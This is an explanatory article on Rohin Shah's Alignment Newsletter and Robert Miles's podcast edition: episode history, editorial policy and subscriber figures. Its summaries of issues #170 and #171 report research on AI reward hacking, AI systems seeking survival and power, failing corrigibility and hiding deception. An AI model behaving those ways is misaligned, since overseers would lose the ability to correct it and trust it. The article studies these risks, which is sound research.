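# The Alignment Newsletter Podcast: Robert Miles's audio edition of Rohin Shah's newsletter

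## The newsletter, who wrote it and who read it aloud

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication in which Rohin Shah, a computer scientist, and a changing group of helpers summarised new research on AI alignment and gave their opinions of it. It ran to 173 issues between April 2018 and July 2022 and came out weekly for most of that time. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, recorded the audio edition, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, starting partway through the newsletter's run.

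AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles asked whether a system that chooses its actions to reach goals has the same goals as you. The owners of a weak system with the wrong goals can switch it off and try again, but a capable system acting in the wider world may take the off switch into account when it plans.

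The podcast took almost all of its content from the newsletter. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018), the page that collects the issues on the forum LessWrong, describes a weekly publication "with recent content relevant to AI alignment". The podcast's directory listing, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, repeats that description, adds that this is an audio version recorded by Miles, and gives the author as "Rohin Shah et al." Near the end of the run, in AN #172, Shah still told email readers in a footer that they could listen instead. At least one earlier issue linked to its recording with a warning that it might not be up yet, so the email evidently went out without waiting for the recording.

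### From a seminar to a public email

In early 2018 Shah was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. At one of its seminars, someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already tracked and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do it all himself. To save his colleagues more time, he also briefly summarised each paper and said who should read it.

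The emails, five in all, stayed inside CHAI for just under two months. Shah considered going public early on but held back because he regarded people's willingness to try new things as a limited common resource that every launch depletes. He thought that if two to five alignment newsletters had already appeared and failed, readers would have expected the same of the next one and would not have subscribed. So he worked on the format in private first. He also made an internal commitment to keep going for at least six months, as long as most other people found the result valuable, and later changed this to a rolling three-month commitment. A year on, he still thought the policy had been right, though he admitted that he could not point to any good outcome from it.

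AN #1 went out on 9 April 2018 to Shah and one test recipient. He then announced the newsletter publicly and put versions of the five internal emails in its archive. At that point, the newsletter was meant only to list the week's relevant reading for technical safety researchers and help them decide what to read. Over the following months, the summaries grew until some could replace reading the paper. Shah's one real regret about the launch was that he had not first studied other newsletters, such as *Import AI*, in detail. He thought he might then have seen the value of opinions and fuller summaries from the start.

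### The database

Before the first public issue, Shah moved his reading notes from a Google Doc to a spreadsheet and wrote a script that generated the email from it. The spreadsheet became public and came to hold every summary the newsletter published, and Shah eventually considered it the main product. He asked readers to think of him as "the guy who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment-related papers" and incidentally sent out its changelog (a list of what is new) once a week, rather than as the person who summarised a bunch of papers every week. On that view, Miles was reading out the changelog, and the searchable archive that Shah wanted people to notice has no obvious equivalent in audio.

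Shah used the database a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had thought of a paper long ago, and sometimes to do a literature review or find something he half remembered. He suspected it helped him more than anyone else, since the categories were his own and he read far more than the typical researcher. Still, in early 2021 he advised busy readers to consider ignoring the weekly email and instead keeping the spreadsheet open, so they could search it for a summary whenever a new paper looked vaguely interesting.

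In 2019 the database contained nothing from before 2018, and it had little on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it is to be a rational agent, because Shah found good work in that area hard to understand. As the amount of research grew, he planned to keep adding links to everything relevant but summarise a smaller share. One reader wondered whether a laboratory with a safety team might already keep such a database internally. Shah, who knew people at the laboratories in question, was 95% confident that none did.

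### What an issue cost

In April 2019 Shah estimated that each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work, about 15 of them his own and the rest from two other writers. When he started, he wanted to read and summarise a lot of papers anyway, so the newsletter added only four or five hours to his week. A year later he was less inclined to read so much, so it added eight to ten hours, although the total time he spent on it had hardly changed.

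Over the first year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, or about 15 hours per weekly issue. He estimated that 300 to 400 of those hours were extra, about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks. These are his own round figures, but they explain much of what happened next, because the newsletter was competing with his research for time and taking up more of it.

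The slow part of producing the newsletter was reading each piece properly and writing its summary. Shah thought he could tell fairly accurately in about five minutes whether a piece belonged in the newsletter. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) estimated that assembling the finished summaries, sending them out for proofreading, fixing typos and updating the database took around half an hour per issue.

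### The other writers

Richard Ngo volunteered in September 2018 and wrote on a variety of topics. Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and concentrated on robustness and uncertainty, meaning how well models perform on unusual or hostile inputs and whether they can detect when they are likely to be wrong. Even with their help, Shah spent about as much time on the newsletter as before, because it was becoming more detailed.

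A reader of Shah's first-year review suggested that he formalise the project, either through a new small publishing organisation or within an existing one, and fund it with a grant or subscriptions. The reader guessed that editing the newsletter could soon be a full-time job. Shah was not keen, as he thought an organisation would bring a high fixed cost for little benefit. He also thought that working on the newsletter full-time would roughly double its length, and he was pretty sure that people already did not read all of it.

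By the summer of 2019, though, Shah could not keep up. Issues were coming out every other week, and he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he probably would have wanted to send out. In August he advertised for a publisher and for people to write summaries and opinions. He wanted help partly because he was short of time. His other work looked more promising to him, and he learned less from reading papers than he once had. He also thought he was getting worse at part of the job. Since starting the newsletter he had developed what he called his own idiosyncratic beliefs, and he found it harder to read a post from its author's point of view. He expected to do worse than before at an Ideological Turing Test, which requires stating an opposing position well enough to pass as someone who holds it. He hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinion.

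The terms were fairly demanding for work that might have been unpaid. Applicants had to be likely to write at least 20 summaries over time, four of them in the first month, unless they had deep expertise in a neglected topic such as formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a program behaves as specified. They also had to write a sample summary and opinion, and Shah expected the application to take between one and four hours. He thought he could get a grant to pay the writers if it seemed worthwhile, but he worried a little that the paperwork and tax would take up the time they saved him. He offered them practice in analytical writing, some feedback and possibly career capital, since the newsletter had made him well known in some communities.

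At least one contributor seems to have gained in that last respect. Asya Bergal, a researcher, became a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that makes many of its grants to AI safety projects. The fund announced her appointment in a document titled *September 2020* (2020), citing her newsletter summaries and opinions as evidence of technical proficiency.

The reorganisation took about five weeks. On 28 September, CHAI's short notice *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reported eight active summarisers, a formal application process, standard norms for the work and a new publisher, Georg Arndt. The notice opens by describing a team of people paid to summarise content, but according to its list of changes, everyone who helped had the option of pay. It is unclear how many took it. Shah later said there were six recruits, which together with Ngo and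 Hendrycks would make the eight.

The scheme mostly worked. The newsletter went back to a weekly schedule, Shah spent less time on it, and the recruits were easier to train than he had expected. But most of them wrote a fair number of summaries and then gradually stopped contributing. By early 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half had stopped and the others wrote only occasionally, so he was again writing most of the newsletter himself. Arndt, who was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handled publishing and organisation.

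Shah decided against recruiting every so often to keep up the number of writers. By then he was covering fewer papers and saw the newsletter as being about his own views, so he did not need a large team. In 2019 he had hoped for nearly the opposite, that more writers would dilute his views, but he seems to have been content with the change. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Alignment Newsletter*, which has information up to May 2022, still credits him with running the newsletter and writing most of its content.

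### Shah, Miles and the audio edition

Shah's own position changed during the run. In September 2020 Oliver Habryka, another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that Shah was about to leave CHAI. He added that most of Shah's impact there seemed to have come from distilling other people's research and building up the field, more than from novel research. Shah moved to the AI company DeepMind, and the newsletter began to carry a note that it represented his personal views and not his employer's. He stayed in the field after the newsletter stopped. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI Safety and Alignment at what is now Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can act across a very wide range of tasks.)

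Before the podcast, Miles had explained AI safety on Computerphile, a popular YouTube channel about computer science, and on his own channel. Habryka called him the first skilled person among those worried about existential risk to work full-time on video. Miles could work slowly because he lived on grants and donations from his audience through Patreon, and did not rely on YouTube for income. He told Clearer Thinking that perfectionism gave him "a very sporadic release schedule" and that he often threw a video away partway through. Newsletter issues came to him already written, which presumably made an episode far easier to finish than a video. More recently he has continued to make videos and has been project owner, mostly in an advisory role, of AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI safety.

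Miles's role in the newsletter is somewhat unclear. The guest biographies in Clearer Thinking and in Machine Ethics' *Pages tagged*, an index of that show's interviews, describe him as someone who "runs" the podcast, but the podcast's own listing credits him only with recording it. When Shah described the newsletter's team in early 2021, he named Arndt and Bernath and gave the number of summarisers, but did not mention Miles. This would fit Miles producing the audio more or less independently. A similar arrangement already existed for translations. By April 2019, Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate the newsletter into Mandarin, and Shah simply copied the translations onto the newsletter's main page.

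Neither Shah nor Miles seems to have explained publicly why they made an audio edition, who proposed it or whether anyone paid for it. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles $60,000 in September 2020 for videos and for communication and media support to AI safety organisations. The second purpose could loosely cover the podcast, but the grant report does not mention it. CHAI offered to pay everyone who helped with the newsletter, which might have included a narrator. Miles has written that he did not keep very good track of his grants.

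Miles comes closest to explaining his motive in a general view he gave Clearer Thinking in 2021. He argued that people name the most respectable source they can get away with, so they credit a book when they really read a summary or watched a video. Less prestigious media therefore have more influence than people report. He was explaining why he worked on YouTube, but the argument would apply equally well to a spoken digest of research papers.

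In a comment on *announcing the inside view podcast*, a post that launched a different show, someone who summarised for the newsletter wrote that they disliked audio as a way to communicate information. They would probably not cover the new show's episodes while it had no transcripts. Each episode of Miles's podcast already had a text version, since it began as a written issue of the newsletter.

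## The episodes: when they ran, what they contained and how they stopped

Miles was recording the newsletter by November 2019, when it was about a year and a half old. On 20 November, Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, put a link to an audio version at the top of the issue and noted that the recording might not be up yet. A slightly earlier issue, apparently AN #72, has the same link. The note would make little sense unless Shah wrote it on the day, so he probably didn't add the links to old posts afterwards.

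The podcast had probably not been running for long. CHAI's list of recent changes to the newsletter, dated 28 September 2019, did not mention an audio edition. This is weak evidence, since the list was mostly about pay, staff and procedures. Still, a podcast read by a well-known presenter would have been an obvious thing to include, so the first recording seems most likely to date from October or early November 2019.

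### Counting the episodes

The first issue Miles read is harder to identify. The podcast's feed, the file that apps check for new episodes, contains 100 episodes, and Shah's listing on the podcast site Podbean gives the same number. Counting back 100 from #173 gives #74, which went out on 20 November with an audio link. But 100 is a suspiciously round number, and podcast hosts often limit a feed to a fixed number of recent entries, so episodes older than #74 may have been removed. The audio link in the slightly earlier issue suggests that there was at least one.

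The record is much clearer for the later part of the run. The episode lists in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast* and on Chartable, a podcast tracking site, together cover every issue from #120, which Miles released on 7 October 2020, to #173. He recorded the difficult issues as well as those about the newsletter itself, such as *Our three year anniversary!* (#145) and *The newsletter's editorial policy* (#149). He did not record the longer three-year retrospective, which Shah posted separately, without an issue number.

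Someone who relied on the audio would therefore have missed about the first 70 issues, unless Miles recorded some of them later.

### One issue, one voice

Each episode was a recording of one issue, without interviews, and Miles was the only credited reader. Episodes included the newsletter's opinions and job advertisements as well as the summaries of the week's research that Clearer Thinking mentioned in its description of the podcast.

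An issue normally opened with the highlights, the items Shah thought most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. The next section covered technical AI alignment, under subheadings such as "problems" or "learning human intent", and some issues then had a section on AI governance or near-term concerns. A section on other progress in AI followed, with papers on subjects such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). The issue ended with news, mostly about jobs, fellowships, contests and events.

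Within these sections, each entry gave a title, usually the authors, and the name of the person who had summarised it. The summary followed, and then often an opinion under the name of whoever held it. These labels matter more in the recording than on the page because Miles reads everyone's views. In #170, for example, a contributor credited as Zach gives his opinion of a paper on reward hacking (AI systems exploiting flaws in the way they are scored), and Shah immediately adds his own. Both write in the first person, so "I" in an episode usually means someone other than Miles. Episode #169 included Shah's summary of an interview he had given to a different podcast.

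Some issues broke the pattern. #163 is a single long essay on finite factored sets, a mathematical theory by Scott Garrabrant that can be used to infer causes from statistical data. It has no highlights or news, and Shah warned at the start that he had interpreted the results more freely than usual. #172 contains only an apology and twelve announcements.

### How long they were, and how closely Miles followed the text

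Most episodes lasted about a quarter of an hour. My Podcast Data gives exact lengths for episodes from #120 on. Their median is around 15:40, and about four in five are between 12 and 18 minutes long. A few were much longer, including #159 (27:00), on agents that learn to experiment, and #121 (26:39), on forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. The essay on finite factored sets took 19:27, and #172 took only 5:52.

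Judging by these lengths, Miles probably read the issues more or less whole. The text of #172 is about 800 words long, #171 about 2,100, #173 about 2,500 and #163 about 2,800. If he read all of it, his speed was between 135 and 150 words a minute in each of the four, an ordinary pace for reading aloud. If he had regularly left out the news or the more technical passages, the apparent speed would have varied much more between episodes. The clearest case is #172, which would have lasted less than a minute without its announcements.

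The arithmetic doesn't show how Miles handled material that is awkward to say aloud. In #163, Shah writes out a small example in full as a set of sets of sets, with three layers of curly brackets, and calls it a "castle of abstractions". #173 has equations with subscripts and exponents. Just before them, Shah tells readers they can safely skip to his opinion, which is harder to do in a podcast app than on a page. Miles may have read such passages symbol by symbol, paraphrased them or sent listeners to the written version. This can't be determined from the catalogue, so someone would have to compare the recordings with the text.

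Tables may have caused less trouble. When Shah wanted to reproduce a paper's table of risks in #173, he wrote it as a numbered list of six items, each with a sentence or two of explanation, which works reasonably well in speech. Links work less well. The summaries are full of references to earlier issues, such as "(AN #121)", and places where the word "here" links to another page. A listener would have had to find these in the text.

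Miles also had to work quickly, because the news went out of date. In #171, Shah mentioned a talk that had taken place on Thursday 20 January 2022, and the episode was out by Sunday 23 January, the day applications closed for one of the fellowships in that issue. Episodes #168 and #170 each came out one day before an application deadline. The research summaries would have been just as useful a week later.

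### Where people could find it

Libsyn, a podcast hosting company, hosted the feed. The description of #169 ends with what looks like the email's footer, which includes an invitation to subscribe to the podcast and addresses for the feed, Apple Podcasts, Spotify and Google Podcasts. Other directories also carried the show. Shah's listing is on TuneIn, for example. Podbean has a button for the owner to claim the podcast, so Podbean probably added it without being asked.

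The podcast also had a YouTube channel, which the episode descriptions link to from #132, in January 2021. In late 2020 the descriptions contained only a credit for Miles and a link to the newsletter's website, as on Chartable's page for #128, *Prioritizing research on AI existential safety based on its application to governance demands*.

The descriptions changed much more with #163, on 8 September 2021. From then on they contained most or all of the issue's text, so a listener could look up a name or reread a formula without leaving the app. The text is fairly complete on Apple Podcasts, but in Shah's listing in Libsyn's own directory the linked words are missing. Paper titles were links, so the entry for #173 there begins with the name of a paper's first author and never gives the paper's title. Only the last eleven episodes have these long descriptions.

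### The hiatus and the end

From October 2020 to September 2021, Miles released an episode about once a week, apart from a four-week break in May and June 2021. After that, the gaps between episodes grew, according to the dates on Chartable.

| Episode | Release date | Days since the previous episode |
|---|---|---|
| #165 | 22 September 2021 | 7 |
| #166 | 8 October 2021 | 16 |
| #167 | 20 October 2021 | 12 |
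| #168 | 28 October 2021 | 8 |
| #169 | 24 November 2021 | 27 |
| #170 | 8 December 2021 | 14 |
| #171 | 23 January 2022 | 46 |
| #172 | 5 July 2022 | 163 |
| #173 | 21 July 2022 | 16 |

Shah does not seem to have planned the long break after #171. Its news section listed prizes for work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem the Alignment Research Center had just described in a technical report. Shah wrote that he would try to summarise the report the following week, "but no promises". The next issue came more than five months later, and neither it nor the one after contained the summary.

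That next issue was #172, *Sorry for the long hiatus!*, and Miles released the recording on 5 July 2022. Shah explained that he had been too busy to write for several months. He added that he was also "a bit tired of writing it" and had lacked motivation. He intended to start again but did not think he could commit to a weekly schedule. The rest of the issue listed things that he should have advertised earlier but whose deadlines had not yet passed.

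#173 followed on 21 July and looked like a real return. It had all the usual sections and was of normal length. One of the fellowships in its news section was open until the middle of September. Nothing in it suggests that Shah expected it to be the last, but neither his list of issues on LessWrong nor the podcast feed has anything after it.

So Shah did not announce the end in the newsletter. The page on LessWrong still begins "I publish the Alignment Newsletter", and in February 2026 Shah's listing on Apple Podcasts still described a weekly publication. The reasons he gave in #172 were for a gap. It seems fairly safe to guess that they also explain why he stopped for good, because he had a full-time research job and was writing most of a newsletter that took many hours an issue.

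After five months without an episode, Miles returned to record both #172 and #173. Shah then published no more issues, and there is no sign that the podcast ended for any other reason.

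## How papers were chosen, summarised and judged

Shah and the other writers decided what to include and what they thought of it before Miles recorded an episode. In AN #149, in spring 2021, Shah explained how he made these decisions. A couple of readers had asked him in a survey to clarify his editorial policy, and he agreed that it had drifted since 2018. He described his current practice but did not promise to continue it.

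### What got into an issue

In general, Shah summarised an article only if he thought it was of high quality, meaning that it presented something conceptually new that the newsletter had not already covered, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or at least worth considering. Replications therefore rarely qualified, though he could imagine including one if he had doubted the original result. This seems like a gap, because a reader could learn of a surprising result in one issue and never hear whether anyone had reproduced it.

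He also looked for a plausible way the new knowledge could help an alignment researcher. He interpreted this broadly and covered, for example, general progress in machine learning, because he thought a good understanding of how AI develops should be very useful for alignment research.

At first, only a few subfields seemed particularly relevant to Shah, especially reward learning, in which a system works out what people want from their behaviour or feedback. He tried to cover most of the good work in those. Later he became excited about so many subfields that he couldn't keep up, and he relied on quick guesses about how exciting a paper would be. In 2021 he was still trying to cover almost every good new paper or post that dealt directly with alignment, but many good papers that were merely relevant to it went without a summary.

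Shah could also choose only from what he came across. His *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) lists his sources as other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sifting through new preprints. Arxiv Sanity had been his main source of academic work, but by then it had more or less stopped working for him, and he didn't know why.

Shah chose the highlights for their usefulness to most technical researchers, not for their quality or importance. His example was a paper with all the practical tricks needed to make learning from human feedback work. Such a paper could be excellent and have a large effect, but he probably wouldn't highlight it, because many technical researchers don't work with systems that learn this way.

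The commenter who declined to cover another podcast without transcripts also wrote that the newsletter had "a strong bias against audio- or video-only content". This was probably Shah, since he ran the newsletter and the comment describes a policy for all of it. The commenter asked the podcast's host to treat the bias as a fact about the world and not as a request for transcripts. He added that he would usually have skipped the show anyway because he wasn't very interested in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

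### Keeping the summary apart from the opinion

Shah's rule was that a summary should contain things the paper's authors would agree with, and an opinion should contain his own beliefs, which they might not share. His software gave an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary. He often let authors comment on both before publication, and they were usually happy apart from a few nitpicks.

The rule is less neutral than it sounds, because Shah usually left out of the summary anything the authors had said that he thought was wrong. He kept a paper's central claims even if he didn't believe them. He then typically explained his disagreement in the opinion, but not always, for instance if he had already made the point in earlier issues or if explaining it would take too long. So the authors might agree with every sentence of a summary that left out part of what they believed, and a reader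 had no way to tell. This probably made papers look a little better, and a little closer to Shah's own views, than they were.

Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. He thought many papers and blog posts were written more to impress than to convey facts. Even honest ones are biased towards positivity, because people write about ideas they already think are important. A researcher who didn't do the work can put the results in context for readers who know the area less well.

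Shah worried that nobody was giving a fresh view of his own posts, and he saw no easy solution. One entry in AN #149 is an example. It covers a paper on inferring what people want from the current state of the world. If a vase is still intact, for instance, people probably care about not breaking it. Shah disclosed that he was a co-author and called the results promising, but neither he nor anyone else added an opinion.

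### Why the criticism was mild

From the start, Shah avoided strong criticism of any particular piece of research, mainly because he expected to be wrong. If he had a bad impression of a paper or research agenda, he thought there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. He expected the same to be true of any summariser, because authors have intuitions about why their approach might work that they don't write down. He also worried about spreading a mistaken view through the field, and thought that if he attacked a view he disagreed with, he would inevitably be attacking a strawman. He didn't want to alienate people either, even with accurate criticism.

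The 90% is a guess, and Shah may not have interpreted it quite correctly. Most people find it harder to think badly of someone's work after a friendly conversation about it, whether or not their first impression was right.

Shah conceded that the policy had drawbacks. Since he wasn't saying everything he believed, he was more likely to say something false by accident or give a wrong impression. Disagreement is also one of the main ways research makes progress, but he thought it could happen elsewhere. He made his stronger objections on the Alignment Forum, by email and in person. In the newsletter's first year he also put them in a private edition for CHAI, and his software removed them from the public one. It is unclear whether the private edition still existed when Miles began recording.

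He suspected that the policy also lost him some readers, since arguments are more interesting than dry summaries. One reader thought the policy was sensible for a newsletter, but said that without strong negative opinions in it, they were less likely to feel an urgent need to correct something, and so less likely to comment.

The opinions on reward hacking in #170, which are in Shah's podcast listing, give an idea of how far public criticism went. The exchange was polite, but the objection was substantive. The researchers had built four environments with nine flawed measures of success, and AI systems exploited five of the nine. Zach objected that the measures were so obviously wrong that the bad behaviour was not very surprising. Shah partly defended the researchers, pointing out that one measure was the default for its environment and that they had noticed the problem only after training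 large networks on it. But he agreed that future flaws would probably be less obvious.

### From advertisements to explanations

Looking back in 2021, Shah divided his summaries into two kinds. An "advertisement" states a problem and the results, so readers can decide whether to read the paper. An "explanation" also gives the key insights behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon, so readers can learn them without opening the paper. He believed he had moved towards explanations over time. As early as 2019, he often aimed to make his summary of a paper more useful than its abstract, introduction and conclusion. He later devoted whole issues to some topics.

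As the summaries grew longer, the newsletter had room for fewer of them, even though people were publishing more research. Shah could leave more out because he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know. He admitted that he now chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, especially of academic papers. He still considered the newsletter a pretty good overview of the field, but not as good as it had been.

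Shah thought his views had settled soon after the newsletter's first year. As evidence, he mentioned a conversation from August 2019 that he still felt good about, probably AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. In that interview he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from those who focus on the long-term future. Miles was recording the newsletter by that November, so Shah chose the papers for nearly all the recorded issues with a fairly firm and fairly optimistic view in mind.

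Shah therefore warned readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. This applied even to readers who deferred to him on everything, because he often misjudged how important a piece of work was by his own standards. He also chose what would be useful for other researchers to know, so a small advance in learning from human feedback could be very important to the world but not worth telling them about.

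### A view Shah rejected: #171

AN #171 is a good test of the rule about summaries because its first highlight is the case for a position Shah had long opposed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the best-known pessimists about AI. In 2019 Shah said that the most obvious big idea the newsletter kept repeating was his opposition to the school of thought associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

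The highlight covers a debate that Ngo and Yudkowsky held on Discord, a chat service, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. This was the same Richard Ngo who had been the newsletter's first volunteer. In Alignment Newsletter #171 (2022), Shah set out Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

1. Developers will very probably keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world ends, or someone uses the AI for a "pivotal act" that stops a more careless group from ending it.
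2. Both outcomes require plans with enormous effects. The simplest way to get such plans is "consequentialist" reasoning, which means forecasting what will happen, considering obstacles and searching for ways round them. Long lists of shallow heuristics, which is how Shah characterised the deep learning systems of the time, are unlikely to be enough.
3. Developers select systems that can do impressive things, and this will eventually produce consequentialist reasoning. It does not determine what goals the reasoning serves. Most goals give a system reasons to survive and gain power, so catastrophe is what we should expect by default.
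4. None of the remedies that people have suggested seems to prevent this.

Ngo suggested that people might save the world with AI that wasn't intelligent and agentic enough to destroy it, perhaps by using it for alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that any AI helpful enough to make a difference would almost certainly be dangerous already. Ngo also suggested systems that only state plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky thought the plan itself was dangerous, since people could cause their own extinction by following a plan they didn't understand, if the AI had made it for a goal they didn't really intend.

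Ngo further suggested that developers could constrain a system's reasoning, or build systems whose main aim was to produce plans with certain properties, such as deference to a human user. Yudkowsky accepted that both were possible but thought they were difficult, because they tend to weaken consequentialist reasoning, and he didn't expect the first AGI to look like that. Ngo was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky that people would agree not to use the riskiest systems, though the two barely discussed this.

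In his written opinion, Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger and that people would end up building systems that used it. He gave three reasons for being less pessimistic. First, measures like Ngo's can help without solving the problem, because they raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. If an AI only states plans, for example, a deadly plan has to be complicated enough that the people carrying it out don't notice where it leads. Such measures might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. Second, a system's reasoning might turn out to serve a good enough goal without much alignment effort. Third, he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest actions. He called the first two possibilities only "non-trivially probable", so they give reason to doubt that catastrophe is the default but don't show that things will go well. He still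 held this view in December 2025, when he told Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" for catastrophe as the default.

The summary is mostly fair to Yudkowsky. Shah emailed a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo on 6 November 2021, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes it with their corrections. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions, so Shah changed it to Yudkowsky's argument "in this dialogue". The words "by default" in the third step are Yudkowsky's own. Shah's draft said that Yudkowsky thought safe AI research assistants were plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the idea was not plausible at all and compared it to asking for "nonwet water". His reply in the published summary is much closer to this. Shah also made changes for Ngo, including removing a sentence Ngo didn't endorse.

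The summary is weaker on Yudkowsky's reasons. He thought that capable planners naturally tend not to defer to humans. If developers trained a system on safe tasks and then used it for far more powerful ones, he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail" (corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it). The summary in #171 reduces this to a single clause about weakening consequentialist reasoning. Shah had told Yudkowsky that he wasn't clear why Yudkowsky expected this so strongly, which may explain the omission. Without the reasons, Yudkowsky's position looks more like a bare assertion than it was.

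Shah's published opinion also conflicts with what he had told Yudkowsky eleven weeks earlier. In the opinion, he wished the debate had focused more on whether AI that wasn't dangerous could do better alignment research, which he called "a major crux", meaning a point the disagreement depends on. But the two had discussed this on the day Shah sent the draft. Yudkowsky asked what such help would look like concretely, and Shah suggested AI assistants that could label the parts of a neural network in human terms, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that would make it behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that better insight would only give people stronger evidence that their systems were planning to kill them, without giving them a way to stop the systems. Shah then said that this was "not in fact the crux of disagreement". Listeners couldn't have known about the exchange, because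 the log did not come out until March.

In #171, Shah took a different approach to a debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano over whether AI progress would come in sudden jumps. He thought they were mostly talking past each other, so he listed the ideas behind each view and left out their attempts to answer one another. The ideas in favour of jumps included that a project may have little effect until the last of its twenty parts works, and that an AI that can hide only 95% of its deception will wait until it can hide all of it. The ideas against included that a measure of performance tends to improve smoothly when many people are working hard on it. Shah found all these ideas compatible and believed each of them to some degree, though he recognised that the two men presumably disagreed about something they hadn't yet made explicit. The entry is clear, but a list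 of ideas that both might accept explains little about why they were arguing.

### The Chinchilla paper: #173

The second highlight in #173 is an explanation in Shah's sense and includes the mathematics. It covers a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind about how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between making a language model larger and training it on more text.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training data, and C is the total computation, which is proportional to N times D. In Alignment Newsletter #173 (2022), Shah assumed that the best N grows in proportion to C^a and the best D in proportion to C^b. Their product is proportional to C^(a + b) and must also be proportional to C, so a + b = 1 and only a is left to find.

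Hoffmann's team estimated it in three ways, and Shah described the one he liked best. The researchers take a fixed budget, train models of various sizes with it, and record each model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They fit a parabola to the results, and its lowest point gives the best size for that budget. Repeating this for other budgets shows how the best size grows. This method gave a = 0.49, and the other two gave 0.5 and 0.46. An earlier study at OpenAI had put a at 0.74. With ten times the computation, the best model has 10^a times as many parameters and 10^b times as much data:

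| Estimate | a | b | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study | 0.74 | 0.26 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Chinchilla paper, rounded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Chinchilla paper, lowest estimate | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

The team tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters and four times as much data, and it did better on a wide variety of measures. Shah did not explain why the earlier estimate was so different. A likely reason is that OpenAI used the same schedule for adjusting the size of training steps in runs of every length, which made some runs give worse results than they could have.

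Shah gave his opinion on what this meant for forecasts of advanced AI. Since developers could get significantly better models from the same computation, he thought someone extrapolating from recent progress should expect advanced AI sooner. The "bio anchors" method, which estimates how large a model would need to be partly by comparison with the human brain, might give a later date, because training a model of a given size now seemed to need more computation. He wasn't sure whether to reduce the required size as well. A reader argued that the human brain might have too little training data for its size, in which case a much smaller model could match it. Shah thought this was reasonable too, but replied that biological learning might just be more efficient. He had not worked on the paper, but he worked at DeepMind, so he was less of an outsider than the kind of reviewer he had recommended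 in 2019.

The entry also contained a serious mistake. In the podcast's description, Shah says that existing models are "significantly overtrained". Hoffmann's team had found that they were "significantly undertrained", and Chinchilla's success with more data makes sense only if they were undertrained. A reader questioned the word in the comments. Another defended it, arguing that when the computation is fixed, too little training for each parameter amounts to too much for each piece of data. Shah replied that he had meant "undertrained", and he corrected the written issue.

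Nobody seems to have corrected the podcast. The episode's page on Libsyn has the wrong word, as did Shah's listing on Apple Podcasts in February 2026. Miles probably read the wrong word aloud too, since the description appears to preserve the original text. Listeners could have worked out the right answer from what Shah wrote about Chinchilla, but only if they noticed that the two sentences conflicted.

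## Who read and listened, and whether it spread research

Shah published detailed figures for the email edition, but neither he nor Miles seems to have done so for the podcast, so nearly all the evidence about the audience concerns the newsletter.

### Subscribers

In April 2019, a year after its launch, the newsletter had 889 email subscribers. Just over 50% typically opened an issue, and between 10% and 15% clicked on a link. By spring 2021 it had 2,443 subscribers, and about 39% opened an issue and 4% clicked on a link.

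The number of people opening an issue roughly doubled, from about 450 to 950, while the number who clicked stayed around 100. Shah wasn't too worried about the falling percentages, because he expected some people to lose interest without unsubscribing and thought his longer summaries gave readers less reason to open the original. If so, the newsletter sent few people to the papers and spread research mostly through the summaries.

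More than half of the subscribers gained in the first year, 520 people, joined in just seven weeks. The first two of those weeks were due to the launch announcement. Another 112 people subscribed in the week when Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tweeted about his favourite newsletters. Shah did not publicise the newsletter after the announcement, because he thought it was too technical, and too dependent on knowing the basic arguments about AI safety, to be much use to people who found it through publicity.

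Subscriber growth seems to have slowed towards the end. The EA Forum's wiki entry on Shah's newsletter listed over 2,600 subscribers in December 2021 and the same figure in May 2022.

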